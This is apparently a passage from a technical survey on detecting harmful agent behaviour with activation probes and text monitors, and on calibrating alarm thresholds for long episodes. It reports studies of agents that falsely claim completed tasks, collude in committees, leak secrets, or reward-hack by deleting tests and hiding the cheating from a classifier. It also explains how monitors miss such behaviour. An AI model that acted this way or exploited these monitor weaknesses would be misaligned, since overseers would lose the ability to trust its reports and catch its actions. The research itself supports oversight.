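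Agent transcripts contain many more misleading cues than short prompts do, in text that the agent only reads. This text may include a log of an attack, a test file with a malicious request, or a manual on recovering a password. It resembles the harmful prompts in a typical training set, even though none of it is an action by the agent.

### A harmless episode on the same topic

Suppose a developer trains two probes to distinguish short requests to steal passwords from ordinary questions. One probe happens to learn to detect the topic of passwords, and the other learns to detect theft. The developer then tests both on agent episodes, scoring each episode by its highest token score. The numbers in this example are invented.

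| What the agent does | Probe that reads the topic | Probe that reads the action |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces old passwords and sends the new ones to a stranger's server | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Replaces old passwords and saves the new ones in the company's vault | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Fixes the layout of a web page | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Both probes have an AUROC of 1 if all the harmless test episodes are like the web page. Episodes like the vault one distinguish the probes, because they differ from the theft only in where the passwords go. When these are the harmless episodes, the topic probe's AUROC is 0.5.

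A mixed test set can hide this. If a share p of the harmless episodes match the harmful ones in topic, the topic probe's AUROC is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × 0.5 = 1 − p/2

When password jobs make up 10% of harmless episodes (p = 10%), the AUROC is a high 0.95, but a threshold low enough to catch the thefts also flags every harmless password job, which is a false positive rate of 10%. Adding more web-page episodes to the test would raise the AUROC without improving the probe.

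Real agents sometimes produce closely matched honest and deceptive transcripts on their own. In *AgentDecept* (2026), Zhang, Yan and colleagues gave agents everyday tasks with a source of pressure, such as a failing tool. One task was to forward an email with a return label that turned out to be unreadable. One agent told the user about the problem, while another wrote its own file, sent it under the original name and reported that it had forwarded the label. The two transcripts share the task, the apps and the obstacle, so a probe has to detect the deception to tell them apart. The benchmark also includes a version of each task without the pressure, but comparing the versions with and without pressure is a weaker test because a probe could separate them by detecting the pressure.

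### Alarming words in harmless text

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to stop probes from reacting to single words in requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. Harmless expert questions use much of the same vocabulary. Earlier developers had trained probes on many harmless texts with these terms, but the false alarms persisted.

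The researchers blamed the pooling rule, because one high-scoring stretch can decide the result. Their probe also uses a rolling window of 16 tokens, but it averages the eight highest window scores instead of keeping only the highest. They trained it with a penalty for uneven scores within a harmless text, which discourages isolated peaks. They exempted harmful texts because a harmful request and its follow-up may be far apart.

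At a false-positive rate of 1%, recall was about 36% higher than with strong earlier designs, a relative gain that would take 50% to 68%. The gain was smaller on chemical weapons. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version of AUROC that emphasises low false-positive rates rose from 78.9% to 81.7%, which is about as large as the variation between training runs.

The eight-window rule also protects less than it seems to against a single extreme token, because the windows overlap. One such token lies in 16 windows and can produce all eight of the highest averages. Any protection against a single word must therefore come mostly from averaging within each window and from how the probe was trained.

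The probe responds to the meaning of a request, not only its spelling. When He and colleagues wrote harmful requests in ciphers that the model couldn't decode, the probe's AUROC was about 0.60. After they fine-tuned the model to decode the ciphers, the AUROC of the same, unchanged probe rose to almost 0.99. The probe could still be detecting the topic of a request rather than its intent.

The exchanges about these weapons averaged only about 3,000 tokens. He and colleagues report that their probe still gets worse on long, harmless conversations full of technical terms, because these produce consistently high scores. An agent that spends a day maintaining a database of viruses would produce a transcript of this kind, so a rule that looks for consistently high scores wouldn't help.

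### Told to collude, or colluding

Researchers often train deception probes by telling a model to be honest in half of the examples and to deceive in the other half. The probe can then learn to recognise the instruction. Let h be the share of cases in which the model lies when told to be honest, and d the share in which it lies when told to deceive. If the two instructions are equally common, a probe that reads only the instruction is right about lying in a share

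½ × [(1 − h) + d]

of cases, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows. With h = 5% and d = 90%, it is right 92.5% of the time. In a control experiment, the researchers inserted responses that made no claim at all, so there was nothing to lie about. Their probes could still separate the two instructions.

In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested this in groups of agents. Three to eight copies of Qwen3-14B act as a committee that discusses a decision for four rounds and then votes. Some members get secret instructions to steer the group toward the option the evidence doesn't support. Each message has at most 512 tokens, so the public discussion never exceeds about 16,000 tokens.

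Earlier tests compared colluders with agents that never received a brief to collude. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same brief, plus a sentence saying that they had decided not to go along with it. They told another group that the choice was theirs, and trained a probe to separate the agents that joined from those that refused. The table gives the AUROC of three probes for distinguishing colluders from the agents that declined.

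| Training data | Full context | Brief and private messages removed |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and agents without a brief | 0.46 | not reported |
| The same, plus agents who declined and other harmless look-alikes | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Agents who chose freely after the same brief | 0.93 | 0.73 |

The first probe had learned to detect the brief. The second mostly recognised the brief and the note about declining, although it had seemed to solve the problem. It lost nearly all its accuracy when the researchers deleted the brief and the note but left the agents' public messages unchanged. The drop was smaller in a code-review task and with two other models, where AUROC without the brief was 0.75 to 0.80. Deleting the brief gives the probe inputs unlike its training data, which may explain part of the loss.

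A further check avoids that problem by looking at colluders that received the brief but never acted on it. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the second probe still flagged 59% of these cases, compared with 90% when the colluders did act. The third probe depends less on the brief, but it caught only 45% of collusion attempts at the same false-positive rate, compared with 86% for the second probe.

A probe that detects an instruction can still be useful because, as Mohsin and Rahman point out, a company may not know that a web page has added a malicious instruction to an agent's context. But an agent that reads the instruction and ignores it would probably trigger the probe too. In a long episode, the instruction also stays in the context and can affect the activations for everything the agent writes afterward.

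The probes can also detect a goal that no prompt mentions. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned some agents on colluders' replies and gave them an honest prompt. The second probe separated these agents from honestly fine-tuned ones with an AUROC of 0.995. At its old threshold, however, it now raised false alarms in 21% to 28% of the harmless discussions. On another research group's episodes, in which agents colluded openly without being told to, its AUROC was 0.50, while a simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.89.

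### Activations compared with text

Comparing a probe with a monitor that reads text is fair only if both have had the same training. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) makes this comparison with agents under pressure to reveal a secret. One agent knows a value, such as an access token, its operator has told it never to share. A second agent openly asks for it for up to 20 rounds, and the first often refuses several times before giving in. The probe reads the activation at the last token of the agent's input, before the agent writes anything.

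Raghav compared each call that leaked the secret only with calls from the same scenario and round. All of these calls face the same kind of request, so a probe can't succeed merely by noticing the pressure. On test episodes with Qwen3-32B, these were the results:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe | 0.98 |
| Word-count classifier trained on labelled calls | 0.96 |
| Commercial text monitor without such training | 0.75 |

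At a threshold that flagged 5.5% of the calls in episodes without a leak, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaks. The untrained monitor caught 10 at a similar false positive rate. The trained classifier's results suggest that most of the probe's advantage came from training on labels rather than from access to activations.

The probe also reacts to the disclosure rather than to the broken rule. When an agent shared the value right after reading it, the score crossed the threshold in 97% to 100% of cases, whether or not the operator allowed sharing. When the agent hadn't just read the value, the probe flagged 61% of forbidden disclosures and 33% of permitted ones. Agents routinely pass on passwords and settings legitimately, so this probe would need a second check on whether the disclosure is allowed.

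A text classifier and a probe with similar scores on a fixed test set can perform very differently once an agent changes how it writes. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, studied *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a good score by cheating, for example by deleting a failing test. They trained a coding agent not to cheat, using a word-count classifier to set the penalty. The agent learned to cheat with almost no comments in its code, and the classifier's AUROC on the agent's own solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14. A probe not used in this training still flagged 96% of the shortcuts.

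### A probe that asks a question

The strongest evidence that probes can transfer to agents comes from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts in which a model makes a true or a false statement. Most are simple conversations that end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a truthful or untruthful reply. Other models wrote almost all of the transcripts.

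The researchers then applied the probes to agents in SHADE-Arena and a similar benchmark, BashArena, where some agents have instructions to carry out a hidden side task. After each tool call, they inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" into a copy of the transcript and filled in the answer. The score is the difference between the probe's output for "Yes" and for "No". The probe reads a short question and answer like those in its training data, however long the episode is, and the model relates them to the rest of the transcript.

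On SHADE-Arena, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor that saw the agents' actions but not their reasoning. On BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The differences were larger at a false-positive rate of 1%. When the agent was Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe's detection rate for harmful steps was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of a monitor based on Kimi K3.

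These probes must detect something beyond the instruction to do the side task if more than 2.6% of the harmless steps come from side-task episodes. These steps precede the sabotage, but the instruction is already in the context. A probe that detected only the instruction would score them the same as the harmful steps. Its AUROC would again be 1 − p/2, where p is the share of harmless steps that come from side-task episodes, so it could reach 0.987 only if p were at most 2.6%.

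The recall figures are optimistic, because Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the same harmless steps that they used for the test. The general question caused false alarms in BashArena's long episodes, so the team instead asked, "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" A company can ask such a specific question only if it knows what kind of harm to look for. The question also adds computation. In tests by Jiang and colleagues on a small model, probes that used such a question took about 31 to 33 milliseconds, while one that read the activations already computed during the agent's work took about 3 milliseconds.

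*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) tested probes trained with explicit instructions to deceive on a version of the reasoning model QwQ-32B that had learned to answer harmful questions dishonestly without any instruction. The probes still separated its dishonest answers from its honest ones, but the test covered only single answers to questions, not agent episodes.

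### Which tokens to score, and when

A developer can keep a probe from scoring text that reveals the label. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained a deception probe on pairs of conversations that differ only in whether the first line describes the assistant as honest or deceptive. In their example, the probe scores 7 of the 56 tokens, all from the assistant's reply. Zhang and colleagues likewise score only the agent's own text, not tool output.

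For a coding agent, this rule excludes most of the transcript and prevents a log or web page from setting off the alarm directly. But that text still influences later activations. The collusion probes, for example, read only the last token of an agent's own message and still detected the brief.

Results differ on whether a probe can rely on a single token. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.72 when they used only the last token of a prompt and its reasoning, compared with 0.91 for the mean and 0.93 for the maximum over all tokens. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), which detects failed steps in agent episodes, also did better with the average over a step. A mistake often shows in the reasoning or in the details of a tool call and may no longer be visible at the last token. Raghav's probe did well with a single token, but that token came just before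 the agent had to respond to a request. A single token probably works best when the model is about to make the decision the probe is meant to detect.

Reading too early can make a good probe nearly useless. Raghav trained probes to answer four questions about Qwen3-32B and tested each on scenarios left out of its training:

| Question | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Will this call leak the secret? | 0.96 |
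| Will the next call leak it? | 0.75 |
| Will the agent leak it in this round or the next? | 0.67 |
| Will the agent ever leak it? | 0.53 |

Reasoning can also make the next action easier to predict. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a simple probe correctly predicted an agent's next move in a navigation task 45.5% of the time before the agent had reasoned and 50.6% afterward, compared with 25% for guessing.

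Reading a probe too late creates a different problem, because the text may already contain the outcome. In the committee experiment, a rule that only checked for votes for the colluders' option detected successful collusion with an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote, but detected nothing before it. A probe that has learned to recognise completed harm may be acceptable for monitoring after the fact, but it can't be expected to detect harm in time to prevent it.

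### Training examples and unseen tasks

The choice of labels can matter more than whether the examples come from the agent itself. Jiang and colleagues collected 173,561 short coding episodes from Qwen3-8B and labelled each one twice, for whether the agent tried to cheat and for whether it succeeded. In tasks where the agent could edit the tests, activation probes trained on attempts detected attempts with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.998. Detectors trained on successes, whether they read activations or text, scored 0.13 to 0.65 at detecting attempts. Most attempts failed, so the detectors trained on successes had learned to treat the typical attempt as harmless.

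Probes trained on examples from other sources can work nearly as well as probes trained on the model's own text. For Qwen3-14B, Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared probes trained on the model's own reasoning with probes trained on existing examples inserted into a fixed question. With maximum pooling, the AUROC was 0.97 for the former and 0.96 for the latter. *Telling FIBS* also had success with text by other models. But when the examples come from instructions to deceive, the wording of those instructions matters a great deal. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the choice of honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in probe performance. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that adding just four writing styles to the training data produced probes that also worked on new styles.

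A probe may also read the activations of a different model from the one that wrote the transcript. Zhang and colleagues collected transcripts from nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and replayed them through GLM-4.7-Flash. This allows probes to be used on agents whose internals are secret. But the probe reads only the second model's representation of the transcript, so it can't detect a deceptive plan that left no trace there.

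A probe has to be tested on tasks that are absent from its training data. Otherwise, if agents usually cheat on one programming problem and rarely on another, the probe can score well by recognising the problem. Jiang and colleagues therefore tested on 315 new problems and compared cheating and honest episodes of the same problem. On this test, a probe that read only the agent's activations had an AUROC of 0.987.

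A detector may depend on one form of cheating. A text-based classifier using 15 features of the code and tests had an AUROC of 0.988 where the agent could edit the tests, but 0.500, no better than chance, where the agent had to cheat in some other way. This failure isn't visible in the classifier's average AUROC over all the problems, which was 0.816.

If harmful episodes in the test tend to be longer than harmless ones, a probe can score well by measuring how much context has accumulated. Probes for long agent episodes therefore need to be compared with a classifier given only length and position features. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) keeps all episodes of a task on the same side of the split and compares its probes with a classifier given only the token position, its logarithm and the number of turns. In the committee experiment,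 a similar classifier, using message length, speaking position, number of messages and group size, separated colluders from ordinary members with an AUROC of 0.883, but its AUROC was only 0.542 when the comparison was with members who had declined the brief.

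## Setting an alarm threshold for a whole episode

Researchers usually measure how often a monitor wrongly flags a single step, message or prompt. A company that monitors agents has to consider the false alarm rate per episode, because one alarm can be enough to stop the agent or send the transcript to a reviewer. In a long episode, this rate can be much higher than the rate per step, so a threshold that looks strict for one step may flag most of the harmless episodes.

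### How false alarms accumulate

Suppose a monitor checks a harmless episode n times and each check raises a false alarm with probability p. If the checks are independent, all of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

probability of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At p = 5%, this is 40.1% for 10 checks, 64.2% for 20 and over 99% for 100.

Checks within one episode are rarely independent, though. When a monitor rereads a growing transcript, the check after step 101 covers everything that the check after step 100 covered, plus one more step. A harmless log of an old attack can raise both scores. If we assume nothing about the dependence, we can say only that

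p ≤ probability of at least one false alarm ≤ min(1, np)

If each of 10 checks has a 5% false alarm rate, the share of harmless episodes flagged could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. It is 5% if the checks always raise their false alarms together, and 50% if no two false alarms ever fall in the same episode. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, concludes that the rate per episode can't be determined from data on single checks, however much there is.

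The share of sessions with a false alarm depends heavily on whether the monitor's errors are concentrated in a few sessions. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a language model approves or blocks the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls. If the errors were independent, a session with 290 such calls would have a 69% chance of at least one false alarm. But suppose that 4% of sessions deal with a sensitive subject, such as security testing, and that the monitor wrongly blocks 10% of the calls in those sessions and none in the others. The error rate per call would still be 0.4%, but only about 4% of sessions would have a false alarm.

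In *Anthropic's Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code (2026)*, one customer reports that about 10% of its sessions include a blocked action. At 0.4% per call, sessions would reach that rate with about 26 independent calls, or with many more calls if the blocks cluster. Some of the blocks were presumably justified, so the 10% figure isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Lowering the false alarm rate per call can increase the number of missed actions. Auto mode's fast first stage blocks 8.5% of harmless calls. A slower second stage, which reasons about the calls the first stage flagged, cuts this to 0.4% but raises the share of missed actions from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped what the user wanted.

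Anthropic therefore limits how much each false alarm disrupts a session instead of trying to eliminate false alarms. The agent gets the refusal as a tool result and looks for another way, and the session stops only after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. If errors were independent, three false refusals in a row would occur in about one in 54,000 sessions of 290 calls. The true rate is probably higher, because an agent that has just been refused often tries something similar.

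### How many harmless episodes a threshold needs

If a company can't tolerate many interrupted episodes, it might decide to flag at most 1% of harmless ones. With 500 independent checks per episode, p has to satisfy

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.01

which gives p = 1 − 0.99^(1/500), or about 0.002%. The company then has to find a threshold with such a low rate and show that it really is that low.

The data this takes follows from a short argument. Suppose the company collects m independent harmless cases and sets the threshold at the highest score among them. Let α be the false-positive rate it can accept, and let t be the score that exactly a share α of all harmless cases exceed. The threshold is too low only if all m cases happened to score below t. Each does so with probability 1 − α, so the chance of this is (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep that chance at or below δ, the company needs

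m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

(The inequality reverses because log(1 − α) is negative.) With δ = 5% (95% confidence) and α = 0.002%, m is about 149,000 harmless checks.

The company can also treat each whole episode as one case and calibrate on the episode's highest score. It then needs α = 1%, and m falls to 299 episodes.

| Accepted false-positive rate per episode | Harmless episodes needed at 95% confidence |
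|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Both methods take about the same amount of text, since 299 episodes of 500 checks contain 149,500 checks. But the first method requires 149,000 checks that are independent of one another, and checks from the same episode aren't. The second requires only that the episodes are independent. Steps within an episode may depend on each other in any way, because the episode's highest score already reflects that dependence. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for agents that choose each tool call based on earlier results.

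A weaker guarantee needs less data. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, also count a false alarm once per sequence, however many steps cross the threshold. One of their two methods keeps the false-positive rate below the target on average over possible calibration sets. If r is the share of n harmless calibration episodes that the threshold flags, the condition is

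(n × r + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target rate

For a target of 1%, 99 episodes are enough if the threshold flags none of them. But the company calibrates only once, and with 99 episodes its threshold has a 37% chance (0.99⁹⁹) of flagging more than 1% of new episodes.

The stronger guarantee makes the threshold stricter than necessary, which lowers recall. A threshold at the highest of 299 scores flags on average one new harmless episode in 300, a third of the rate the company was willing to accept. With more data, the company could use the second or third highest score instead.

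Neither guarantee covers recall, and both assume that future harmless episodes resemble the calibration episodes. Thirty sessions by one developer on one project may provide far less evidence than thirty independent sessions. A threshold calibrated on 20-step sessions also has no guarantee for 500-step sessions.

### A probe that ranked well and caught nothing

Gao tested whether probes with a high AUROC still work when the threshold is fixed in advance. The main test used Qwen2.5-7B as the agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants an instruction in a tool result. Each monitor predicted whether the agent would obey, giving its score right after the agent received the planted text and before its next action.

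The agent attempted each case ten times, with some randomness in its answers. Gao counted false alarms using the highest score among each case's harmless attempts, and detections using the highest score among its harmful attempts. Of the 82 cases, 75 had at least one harmless attempt and 38 had at least one harmful attempt, so 31 cases count in both groups. Gao set the thresholds on 100 other harmless cases, at 95% confidence.

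| Monitor | AUROC | Harmful cases caught, 5% setting | False alarms, 5% setting | Harmful cases caught, 10% setting | False alarms, 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, mean activation | 0.92 (per attempt) | 0 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 4 of 38 | 0 of 75 |
| Probe, last token | 0.80 (per case) | 2 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 20 of 38 | 14 of 75 |
| Text only | 0.79 (per case) | 2 of 38 | 2 of 75 | 22 of 38 | 15 of 75 |
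| Last-token probe and text | 0.80 (per case) | 1 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 22 of 38 | 15 of 75 |

The probe with an AUROC of 0.92 caught no harmful case at its 5% setting. This can happen if, to take an extreme example, 8% of harmless attempts score above every harmful one and the rest score below. The AUROC is then exactly 0.92, but a threshold that flags fewer than 8% of harmless attempts catches no harmful ones. Having ten attempts per case makes the problem worse, because 57% of harmless cases would contain at least one high-scoring attempt if those attempts were distributed at random.

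The other three monitors had the opposite problem at the 10% setting, flagging 18.7% to 20.0% of the harmless cases. This is unlikely to be chance, at least for the last-token probe. Gao calculates that it would raise 14 or more false alarms only 0.17% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. The test used different user tasks, which may have been enough to invalidate the threshold.

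False alarms can also be concentrated in one kind of work. At the 5% setting, the text monitor flagged 2.7% of harmless cases overall but 14.3% of those set in the messaging program Slack. A company whose agents mostly handle messages would have a false alarm rate far above 2.7%.

The ten-attempt design fits a system that retries a task, and Gao warns against reading the results as error rates for a single run. They aren't error rates for one long episode either, although taking the highest of many scores causes the same problem there. The text monitor did much better with fewer attempts. With only the first attempt per case and newly set thresholds, it caught 5 of 14 harmful cases at the 5% setting, compared with 2 of 38 with all ten. Gao made this comparison after the main test, and 14 cases is a very small sample.

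Gao had also set a minimum of 40 harmful cases before the test, and therefore labels the AgentDojo results, which include only 38, as having insufficient support. But two more cases could hardly have made the probe's recall acceptable. It caught none of the 38, which is compatible with a true recall of at most about 9% at the 95% confidence level.

On a second benchmark, ST-WebAgentBench, the probe predicted whether a web agent's task would fail with an AUROC of 0.87. Only 23 independent harmless cases were available for calibration, but a 10% setting requires 29 and a 5% setting requires 59. With too few cases, Gao's procedure sets no threshold, and its false-positive rate is zero only because it never raises an alarm.

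In the same study's two easier tests on prompts, combined monitors had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935. At their 5% settings, they caught 64% of high-stakes inputs and 72% of requests that a model later refused. Both did better than text alone, so Gao doesn't claim that probes are useless.

For the refusal task, Gao tried training a monitor specifically for low false-positive rates. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This shows that the monitor with the higher AUROC can be the worse one to use. A version aimed at the 5% setting failed, with recall falling from 72% to 57%. Gao had already seen the test results, so the success at the 10% setting is only a hint that this training helps.

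### Thresholds that change with length

A company could use different thresholds for short and long episodes. If the monitor runs on finished transcripts, the company can choose the threshold by total length. If it runs during the episode, the final length isn't known yet, so the threshold has to depend on the transcript's length so far.

Using different thresholds for short and long episodes can correct for scores that shift with length. In an invented example, harmless episodes score 0 on average when they are short and 4 when they are long, while harmful ones score 4 when short and 8 when long. Scores in each of the four groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single threshold of 6.33 flags 1% of the long harmless episodes and catches 95% of the long harmful ones, but only 1% of the short harmful ones. With a threshold of 2.33 for short episodes and 6.33 for long ones,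 the monitor catches 95% of harmful episodes and flags 1% of harmless ones at both lengths.

As with probe scores, a new threshold can't help if harmful episodes no longer score higher than harmless ones. If long harmful episodes also scored 4 on average, like the long harmless ones, any threshold would flag the same share of both.

Setting a separate threshold for each length group also takes much more data. Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 harmless episodes per group. About one in a hundred of the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected had more than 1,100 steps, so a company with similar sessions would have to collect about 30,000 to find 299 that long. If the company wants 95% confidence that all of five groups meet the target, it can allow each group a 1% chance of missing it, which raises the number of episodes per group to 459.

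A less demanding method uses some harmless episodes to estimate how the average score changes with position, then subtracts that curve from every score. The single threshold for all lengths is the highest adjusted score in 299 other harmless episodes. This guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 1% over the whole mix of lengths, but the rate for the longest episodes could still be higher.

In robotics, *ReAP* (2026) uses successful runs to set a threshold that varies over time, because normal risk scores differ depending on whether the robot is moving freely, touching an object or grasping it. It considers varying the threshold by time since the start, by the fraction of the run completed, and by fixed stages of the task. The fraction is hard to use for a coding agent because nobody knows during a session how long it will last. Stages such as reading files, editing and deploying might work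 better, if a program can recognise them.

The company must also decide whether long and short episodes should have the same false-positive rate. If the rate for the whole episode is 1% in both cases and the checks are independent, the rate per step must be about 73 times lower in an episode of 1,100 steps than in one of 15. This makes the threshold stricter in the long episodes, which contain a large share of all actions, so allowing them a higher false-positive rate may be worth the extra reviews.

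*E-valuator* (2025) accumulates evidence across steps and uses one alarm threshold for the whole episode. At every step, it estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failed episode than in a successful one. It raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 1/α, which is 100 for α = 1%. The chance of an alarm in a successful episode is then at most α, however many steps there are. This guarantee is exact only if the score distributions at each step are known. In practice they have to be estimated from labelled successes and failures, and long harmful episodes are scarce.

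Schirmer and colleagues compared this method with a single fixed threshold on step-by-step mathematics and on harmful conversations. The fixed threshold detected about as many failures and raised alarms earlier. One version of the accumulating method exceeded its permitted false-positive rate at the 5% and 10% settings on one model. They note that a single threshold doesn't need calibration data at every length, but ignores any tendency of scores to change from step to step. The sequences they tested were far shorter than a long agent episode, where that tendency may matter more.

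Some monitors may not need a length-dependent threshold. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and showed each of them one dangerous command to approve or reject. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the monitor in auto mode caught 89%. The testers got worse as sessions went on, but Anthropic reports that the monitor's rate stayed flat. The monitor reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so its input grows much more slowly than the transcript. However, the longest sessions Anthropic describes had 50 or more earlier prompts, which may be well short of half a million tokens, and Anthropic gives no false-positive rates by length.

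### Updating the threshold in use

A threshold can also become wrong when the agent, its tools or its tasks change. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) keeps adjusting the threshold of a robot monitor after deployment. In simulation, the adjusted threshold's false-positive rate stayed between 8.2% and 8.9%, while a fixed method's ranged from 8.2% to 23.2%. But the adjusted threshold's rate rose to between 19% and 37% when several changes happened at once and failures became common.

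The method updates the threshold only after successful runs. In a test that updated it after every run, the high scores of failed runs pushed the threshold up, and the monitor flagged 29% of failures instead of 94%. Needing to know which runs succeeded is a serious obstacle for agent monitoring, because a company may never learn that a session was harmful, while a robot's failure is usually visible. If the company recalibrates on sessions it only assumes were harmless, the harmful sessions that the monitor missed make the threshold more lenient.

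In the same study, five calibration runs on a real robot were too few to support a 10% threshold, for which the formula requires 29.

### Estimating how much harm gets through

Even with a good threshold, to estimate the share of episodes that are harmful, a company must correct the share flagged, p, for the monitor's recall, s, and false-positive rate, f. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) identifies the correction given earlier, (p − f) / (s − f), as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on medical screening tests.

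The correction divides by s − f, so it magnifies every error when the monitor is poor. With s = 0.30 and f = 0.02, an error of half a percentage point in p becomes 1.8 points in the estimate. If recall is unknown, even a very low alarm rate doesn't show that problems are rare. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on agents that handle transactions for customers, makes this point about a judge that found only about 20% of the known types of problem. If such a judge flags nothing, someone still has to read a sample of conversations to estimate how common the problems are.

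Applying the same correction for judge errors to every agent can also fail badly if error rates differ between agents. They may differ because a judge's recall can fall steeply with transcript length, and some agents produce longer transcripts than others. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which two models answered biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. After the shared correction, Gemma was 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

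The judge had a value of s − f of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Using separate error rates for the two models removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. A method called PPI++ did better. It starts from the share found by human labels and adjusts it:

estimate = share in the labelled sample + λ × (share the judge flags overall − share it flags in the labelled sample)

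The method chooses λ to reduce the variance. As the judge becomes useless, λ goes to zero and the estimate relies on the human labels alone. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of 14.9 points was too large. Fiedler recommends reporting s − f with a confidence interval for every model, and making weaker claims when s − f is low or differs between models.

One could instead correct separately for each kind of transcript. Ameur and colleagues simulated this with 48 groups, defined by length, task type and number of tool calls. With 600 human labels, only 21% of the new episodes belonged to groups with enough labels, and the estimated success rate was off by an average of 18.8 percentage points. With 4,800 labels, the average error was still 7.7 points.

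Checking a random sample of the new episodes worked far better. When people labelled 12% of them, the average error was about 2 points. The method predicts an outcome for every episode and uses the audited ones to correct the predictions:

estimate = average of [mᵢ + (Rᵢ / φᵢ) × (Yᵢ − mᵢ)]

Here mᵢ is the predicted probability that episode i is harmful (or successful, in their simulation), Rᵢ is 1 if a person checked it and 0 otherwise, φᵢ is the probability that it would be checked, and Yᵢ is the person's verdict. If an episode had a 10% chance of being checked and was checked, it counts ten times. The errors in the predictions therefore cancel on average, even if the monitor is much worse on long transcripts.

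Suppose a company has 10,000 episodes, and its predictions add up to 30 harmful ones. It audits 1,000 episodes at random. The predictions for those 1,000 add up to 3, but reviewers find 10 harmful episodes, which is 7 more than predicted. Scaled up to all 10,000 episodes, the difference is 70, so the estimate is 30 + 70 = 100 harmful episodes, or 1%.

In a separate simulation with four agents, the shared correction was off by up to 24.5 points and ranked the agents correctly in none of 250 runs. Both versions of the random audit had a bias below 0.3 points. These data were partly artificial, and Ameur and colleagues have not yet tested the method with live judges on real agents.

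Errors accumulate when audit results are checked repeatedly, much as they do when a transcript is checked repeatedly. In 200 simulated audits that recomputed an ordinary 95% interval after every episode, the interval contained the true value throughout in only 53.5% of audits. An interval designed for continuous checking did so in 99.5%, but it was wider.

Rare harm makes random audits less precise than the simulations suggest. In the example with 10,000 episodes, the estimate of 1% has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. If only one episode in 10,000 were harmful, an audit of 1,000 would probably find none. The company can audit flagged or very long sessions more often, and the formula remains valid as long as every session has a known, nonzero chance of being audited.
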